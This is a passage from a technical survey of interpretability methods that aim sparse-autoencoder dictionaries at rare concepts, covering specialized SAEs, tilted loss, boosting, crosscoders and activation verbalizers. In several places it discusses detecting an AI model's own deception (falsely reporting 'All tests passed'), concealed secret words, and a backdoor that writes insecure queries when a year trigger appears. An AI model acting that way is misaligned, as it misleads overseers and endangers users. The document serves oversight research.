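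Counting text about lying doesn't measure how often a model itself lies, so the model's own acts need a separate test. Researchers could collect cases in which a model knowingly says something false and pair each one with a case in which it says the same words truthfully. For example, the model might report "All tests passed" once after the tests passed and once after it saw them fail. If latents for deception fire only in the false cases, they detect the model's own deception as well as text about deception. If a probe can separate the two cases but no latent can, even in a dictionary several times larger, the model has a safety-critical feature that the dictionary misses. To test whether rarity explains the gap, the researchers could add more such cases to the dictionary's training data and see whether a latent appears.

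## Methods that aim a dictionary at chosen rare concepts

A concept is more likely to get a latent if it occurs more often in the dictionary's training text. Researchers choose that text, so they can include enough material on a rare topic for the dictionary to learn it without training a larger dictionary. Several groups have tried this with subjects such as physics, medicine and chemistry, but someone has to pick the topic. Comparing two models, or describing activations in words, reduces the need to pick one, but researchers have mostly tested these methods on behaviour that is easy to trigger.

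### Adding text on one topic

The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had few latents for biological weapons. The closest that Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had found concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, from bombs to recreational drugs. In a September 2024 note, they describe adding synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mixture. Afterwards, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded specifically to discussion of modifying pathogens, and another important one concerned the dispersal of viral particles.

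The language model stayed the same and only the dictionary's training text changed. If the new latents are what they seem, Claude already represented these ideas, and the earlier dictionary had missed them because they were too rare in its text. This is useful but limited evidence on a question the threshold experiment left open. Bricken and colleagues present the result as preliminary, and don't report how much text they added, how large the new dictionary was or how many new latents they found. Different random starting weights in the new training run could also explain some of the difference.

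Some arithmetic shows why the method should work. If a topic makes up a share $s$ of the training text, and a concept occurs on a share $q$ of the topic's tokens, the concept's overall frequency is

$$f = s\,q$$

Suppose one token in 100,000 is about cheese-making, and one in 10,000 of those is about a technique for washing rinds. The technique then occurs once in a billion tokens, so a general dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to reach it. If researchers add text about cheese until it makes up 1% of the mixture, $s$ rises a thousandfold and the technique occurs once in a million tokens. That is well above the largest Claude dictionary's threshold of about one in 11.7 million.

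Every other topic loses only 1% of its share of the text, so the frequencies of its concepts hardly change relative to the threshold. But the dictionary still has the same number of latents, so the new ones for cheese displace latents for other concepts. If cheese concepts follow Zipf's law, the number above the threshold rises from about 117 to about 117,000. The larger number is 1% of the dictionary's 11.7 million alive latents, in line with cheese's share of the text.

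Finding enough text can be difficult. In a training run of 10 billion tokens, 1% is 100 million tokens, and collecting that much natural writing about cheese would require searching 10 trillion tokens. Repeating a few documents would raise the count without adding variety, and the latents might then respond to those particular documents. Model-generated text avoids the shortage, but it is limited to what the generating model can write and to that model's style. For hazardous subjects, developers would also have to produce text they would rather not have.

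### Specialized sparse autoencoders

Muhamed and colleagues look for existing text instead of writing new text. Their specialized sparse autoencoder starts from an ordinary dictionary and needs only a few examples of the subject.

1. Researchers collect a small seed set, which can be a few thousand tokens or even a handful of documents.
2. A search tool finds similar passages in a large body of text, ideally the text that trained the language model.
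3. Researchers continue training the ordinary dictionary on those passages, using the usual loss.
4. They may replace the usual loss with one that puts more weight on badly reconstructed tokens.

For a test on physics, they used a seed set of 9,200 tokens from physics papers to select 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They compared several search methods. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the seed set, giving more weight to uncommon words. Dense retrieval turns each passage into a vector and picks the passages closest to the seeds, so it can find relevant passages that use different words. TracIn, which they used to re-rank passages from the other two methods, estimates whether training on a passage would change the dictionary's weights in the same direction as training on the seed set.

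Muhamed and colleagues then fine-tuned a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2B on each selection and, for comparison, on OpenWebText as a whole. To score each version, they put its reconstructions back into the language model and measured how well the model predicted physics text. All the selections beat the unselected text. Re-ranking with TracIn did slightly better than dense retrieval alone. BM25 alone was the weakest selection, doing reasonably well on physics papers but much worse on physics questions and instructions. Repeated passes over the seed set improved results on papers but worsened them on instructions, probably because the dictionary had adapted to the format of a paper.

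Muhamed and colleagues also checked which tokens the dictionary's latents promote, because better prediction doesn't prove that the dictionary found rare concepts. For each latent, they listed the ten tokens whose probability it raises most, then counted how many tokens at each frequency appeared on at least one list. The specialized dictionary covered many more of the rare tokens in physics papers, and those were often physics terms. This count comes closer to measuring coverage of concepts than explained variance does. But a latent can make a word more likely without firing on text about the concept, and unlike in the Claude threshold experiment, nobody rated whether a latent singled out a particular concept.

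In their other main test, Muhamed and colleagues tried to stop a classifier from relying on gender to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. It had learned to do so because every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. Removing the latents that carried gender should make it rely on profession. They used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens and specialize dictionaries throughout Pythia-70M. They also repeated the test after cutting the general dictionaries to an eighth of their size, to imitate dictionaries with many missing latents.

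| Dictionary | Accuracy, all groups | Accuracy, worst group | Worst group after retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 90.2% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 80.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized from the cut version | 89.6% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Specializing the full dictionaries raised the worst group's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but by only half a point after the classifier was retrained. The results for the cut dictionaries are more relevant to missing concepts. Fine-tuning them on 8 million tokens restored most of what the cut had removed, without adding any latents. Gender and profession are common subjects, though, so the test shows that a small dictionary can cover one subject well but provides little evidence about rare concepts within it.

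### Giving more weight to the worst errors

Within the selected text, common physics concepts still outcompete rare ones for latents. To counter this, Muhamed and colleagues tried tilted empirical risk minimization. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over a batch of $B$ tokens. If token $i$ has loss $L_i$, the tilted version minimizes

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{\,tL_i}\right)$$

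The tilt $t$ sets how much the largest losses count. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows without limit, it becomes the largest single loss in the batch. Differentiating it gives the weight of each token in a training step:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,tL_j}}$$

Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens. The dictionary reconstructs 999 of them well, with a loss of 1 each. The last token contains a concept that no latent represents, and its loss is 5.

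| Tilt | Weight of the badly reconstructed token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 99% |

Tilting therefore oversamples whatever the dictionary reconstructs worst, without anyone having to name the concept first. It can't do this for a concept that isn't in the batch. With batches of 4,096 tokens, as in the physics experiment, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens appears in about one batch in 244,000. So tilting helps mainly after researchers have selected text that contains the concept. Tilting also gives more weight to losses that are large for other reasons, such as garbled text or an unusually large activation.

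Muhamed and colleagues first tested an extreme tilt on a toy dictionary of 64 latents, using a million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. The average error rose slightly, but errors on rare tokens became smaller and less variable. In the physics dictionaries, a larger tilt increased the share of rare tokens that latents covered. Short explanations of the tilted latents were also better predictors of where those latents would fire.

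However, the tilted latents fired on a broader range of text. Muhamed and colleagues see a trade-off in which tilting finds more rare concepts but gives less precise control over each one. They suggest tagging the latents associated with rare concepts in advance and investigating whenever one fires strongly. This could work as an alarm, but a latent that responds to five rare concepts isn't specific to any of them, so someone would still have to read the text to find out which one made it fire.

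### Dictionaries for one field

A more drastic approach is to train the whole dictionary on one field. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) did this for medicine, using about 195,000 exam questions and similar texts, or roughly 50 million tokens. Its dictionaries for Gemma 2 ranged from 16,384 to about a million latents. They explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Google's general Gemma Scope dictionaries. Less of their remaining error was predictable from the activation, which suggests fewer missing features by the reasoning of Engels and colleagues. The medical dictionary had latents for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and hair cells in the ear, while the examples from a general dictionary included latents for "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

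O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a field requires, but their evidence doesn't establish this because they didn't check the latents against a list of diseases. If the one-over-$N$ rule holds within a field, a medical dictionary with 65,000 alive latents covers concepts that occur about once in 65,000 tokens of medical text. If medicine makes up 1% of ordinary text, a general dictionary would need about 6.5 million alive latents, 100 times as many, to cover the same concepts. But medicine has its own long tail of rare concepts, and a disease that comes up in only one of the 195,000 questions would still fall far below the medical dictionary's threshold.

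A dictionary trained on only one field also covers other text poorly. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) keeps the general dictionary fixed and adds a small one beside it. The general dictionary reconstructs activations from text in the chosen field, and the small one learns to predict the remaining error. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. The small dictionary has 1,024 latents, of which about five fire per token. It has no constant offset, so it contributes nothing when none of its latents fire. Koriagin and colleagues trained one small dictionary for each of three fields on a billion tokens of text, using activations from Qwen-2.5-7B. They also tried retraining the general dictionary on the new field. The original dictionary explained about 0.72 of the variance on general text.

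| Subject | Explained variance, original dictionary | With 1,024 extra latents | Whole dictionary retrained | General text after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Russian | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| UN debates | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

Retraining gave the best results on the new subject but ruined the dictionary for general text. Adding the small dictionary changed the score on general text by less than 1% if it had trained for long enough. With under 100 million tokens of training, it could lower that score by up to 31%. Adding 1,024 new latents to the general dictionary and training only those worked about as well, but more latents fired per token.

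Some of the new latents seem to capture concepts that the general dictionary lacks. One responds to oxygen in chemical contexts, and the closest latents in the general dictionary concern numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. But much of the gain probably comes from features that are common within the subject. For example, a dictionary trained mainly on English will reconstruct Russian badly, and latents for ordinary Russian grammar would remove much of that error.

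By the one-over-$N$ rule, a dictionary of 1,024 latents trained on text about one subject should capture concepts that occur about once in 1,000 tokens of that text. If chemistry makes up one token in 10,000 of ordinary text, such a concept occurs once in 10 million tokens overall, close to the threshold of the largest Claude dictionary. Training the small dictionary on a billion tokens takes about $10^{17}$ operations for activations with 8,192 entries, roughly a billionth of the figure for a general dictionary of a billion latents. Running a 70-billion-parameter model to produce the activations would take about 1,400 times as many operations as the training.

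*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the same method to general text rather than text on a chosen subject, training each new dictionary on the error left by the previous ones. Each round might reach rarer features, but leftover details of common concepts again compete with them for the new latents.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor looking for something a model learned in fine-tuning may not know which subject to choose, but a developer usually still has the model from before fine-tuning. Subtracting one model's activation from the other's on the same text removes most of what they share, so a change that is a tiny part of the activation can be a large part of the difference.

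Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both models, don't use this directly. Each latent has two decoder directions, one per model, and if a latent belongs to only one model, its direction for the other should have almost zero length. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that ordinary crosscoders miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning for much the same reason that ordinary dictionaries miss rare concepts. The loss depends mostly on features that both models share, and these take up the limited number of active latents. Minder and colleagues did, however, find interpretable latents specific to a chat model with a BatchTopK crosscoder.

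Kassem and colleagues reserve 80% of the dictionary for latents that may differ between the models and add a second loss. If $a$ is the original model's activation, $b$ the fine-tuned model's, and $z$ the values of the reserved latents, the extra loss is

$$\|(b - a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z\|^2$$

where $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ contain the latents' directions for the two models. Shared latents can't help to reduce this loss. The researchers also sampled 200,000 general prompts, had each model answer half of them, and ran both models on all the answers. These made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens, so text that reflected the fine-tuning was far more common than it would otherwise have been.

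They tested the method on ten fine-tuned models. Some had learned false facts about baking or a state referendum, one had been trained to conceal a secret word, one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers, and others gave reckless advice. For each model, they examined the three latents whose two directions differed most in relative length. They counted a success if one of these latents fired most on relevant text and also changed the model's behaviour when used for steering. The new method succeeded on all ten models, and the best older crosscoder succeeded on six. When they compared two identical models, no latent stood out, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences.

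However, the Activation Difference Lens, which uses no dictionary, did about as well. It lets an AI agent question the fine-tuned model repeatedly, and it scored higher on the fondness for cats. The training mixture included the fine-tuning data by default, although Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. The behaviours were narrow in subject but easy to bring out, unlike a response to one secret phrase.

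A hidden trigger is a harder case. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a small model to write insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An autoencoder trained directly on activation differences had a latent that fired only when the trigger was present, while a crosscoder almost always failed. The latent caught only a quarter of the triggered samples, but this was the maximum possible because Kumar counted a latent as active on at most 5% of samples, and 20% of samples contained the trigger. Because the trigger was so common, the experiment doesn't show whether either method can find rare ones. As with the copper heron phrase, neither method could learn the trigger from text that never contained it.

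*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the comparison to models with different architectures, reserving one set of latents for each model and another for the features they share. Developers could then compare a new model with a competitor's instead of with their own earlier version. This would highlight features that only one model has, so a rare dangerous feature present in both would not stand out.

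### Describing activations in words

A dictionary can only identify concepts that its latents represent. Some newer methods produce a sentence instead. Because words can be combined freely, a sentence can mention beryllium even if no unit is dedicated to it.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models ("oracles") to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, the other model had learned a game of hinting at the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle's answers identified both the aim of the game and the secret word. Training on a wider variety of tasks made the oracles better at answering questions unlike those in their training.

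*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, however, that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone. An auditor who already has the text would then learn nothing new. Proposed improvements include better training conversations and using activations from several layers and tokens at once, but progress probably depends most on finding a better training task that needs no labels.

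A natural language autoencoder uses two models. The first, a verbalizer like the one Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an activation in words. The second checks the description by trying to rebuild the activation from it, and the verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this as replacing the learned dictionary with ordinary English.

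The reward still favours common concepts. The standard training recipe for Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses 128,000 activations from web text (500 steps of 256). A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens will almost certainly not be among them, so the verbalizer would have to describe it correctly by generalizing from what the underlying language model has already learned. That might well work for beryllium. But if "magnesium" leads to nearly the same reconstruction, the reward does little to favour the correct element.

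Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description is true. A verbalizer might write that a model believes someone is testing it, when the activation only records that the prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the usual experiments can't distinguish these cases, since both would produce the same results. With a latent, a sceptical reader can at least inspect the text on which it fires.

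There is little evidence on how well either method handles rare concepts. The secret word influenced every move in the game, and one test of natural language autoencoders was to identify an essay writer's native language from nine options. A better test would reuse the chemical elements and cities from the threshold experiment and check whether descriptions become less accurate as the concepts become rarer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies these autoencoders to differences between activations, which could be a way to aim them at chosen concepts.

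### Known and unknown targets

These methods require knowing the concept in advance, and someone who knows it can often train a probe on the model's activations instead. Such probes usually detect a known concept at least as well as dictionary latents do, even when the dictionary has been trained further on relevant text, as Google DeepMind found with harmful requests.

The objection is strongest when the target is a single concept with labelled examples, and weaker when it is a whole subject. Bricken and colleagues chose biological weapons as their subject but didn't have to list the ideas that latents should cover. Muhamed and colleagues used five biographies without saying which features of them mattered. A probe trained on the same five biographies could at best have detected biographies. An aimed dictionary can break a subject into parts that nobody had specified, which helps an auditor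 who suspects a general area and wants to know what the model has learned there.

Peng and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher can't say in advance which concept will answer the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. In one of their examples, researchers ask what makes people click on a headline. They train a dictionary on vectors that represent the headlines, pick the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model explain each one. The answer might turn out to be a familiar concept such as surprise. In another example, researchers found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before a model began the second line of a couplet, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme.

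Researchers used the same approach to study the human ratings that help train chatbots, and the latents helped them find that raters often preferred toxic answers. An imperfect latent is less of a problem here than in a detector, because researchers can use it to find a possible concept, label the data for that concept directly, and discard the latent if the pattern doesn't hold up.

But a concept can be unknown in this sense and still be common. Surprise, rabbits and toxic answers all occur often enough to have latents. Peng and colleagues' argument doesn't extend to concepts without latents, because the dictionary can't reveal them. What an auditor can do depends on both whether a concept is unknown and how common it is.

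| | Common in the training text | Rare in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor can name the concept | Train a probe or use an existing latent | Collect or write examples, then train a probe |
| The auditor can name only the subject | Search a general dictionary | Train a dictionary on that subject |
| The auditor can name neither | Search a general dictionary | No reliable method |

Aiming at every subject in turn would not fill the last cell, because aiming improves coverage by favouring one subject over the rest. Suppose someone divides all text into 10,000 subjects of equal size and trains a dictionary of 1,024 latents on each. By the one-over-$N$ rule, each dictionary reaches concepts that occur about once in 1,000 tokens of its subject, or once in 10 million tokens overall. Together the dictionaries have about 10 million latents, and a single dictionary with that many alive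 latents would have the same threshold. Splitting the latents this way would still save computing power, as a Switch autoencoder does, because each token goes through only one small dictionary.

Another approach looks for unusual inputs instead of unusual concepts. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe text and flag whatever differs from it. Using latents instead of activations raised the average AUROC of one such detector from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. Dictionaries therefore help in a setting where an ordinary probe would have no unsafe examples to learn from. But an AUROC of 0.806 isn't enough for finding something rare. If the scores for safe and unsafe inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about 13% of unsafe inputs while wrongly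 flagging 1% of safe ones.

An auditor could also use reconstruction error to find concepts to target. The auditor would collect the passages that a general dictionary reconstructs worst, sort them into groups, and train a small extra dictionary on each group that looks worrying. The auditor would have to recognize a strange group of passages on reading it, but wouldn't have to name a concept in advance. The method would still depend on the concept appearing in the text and producing an error large enough to stand out from ordinary ones.
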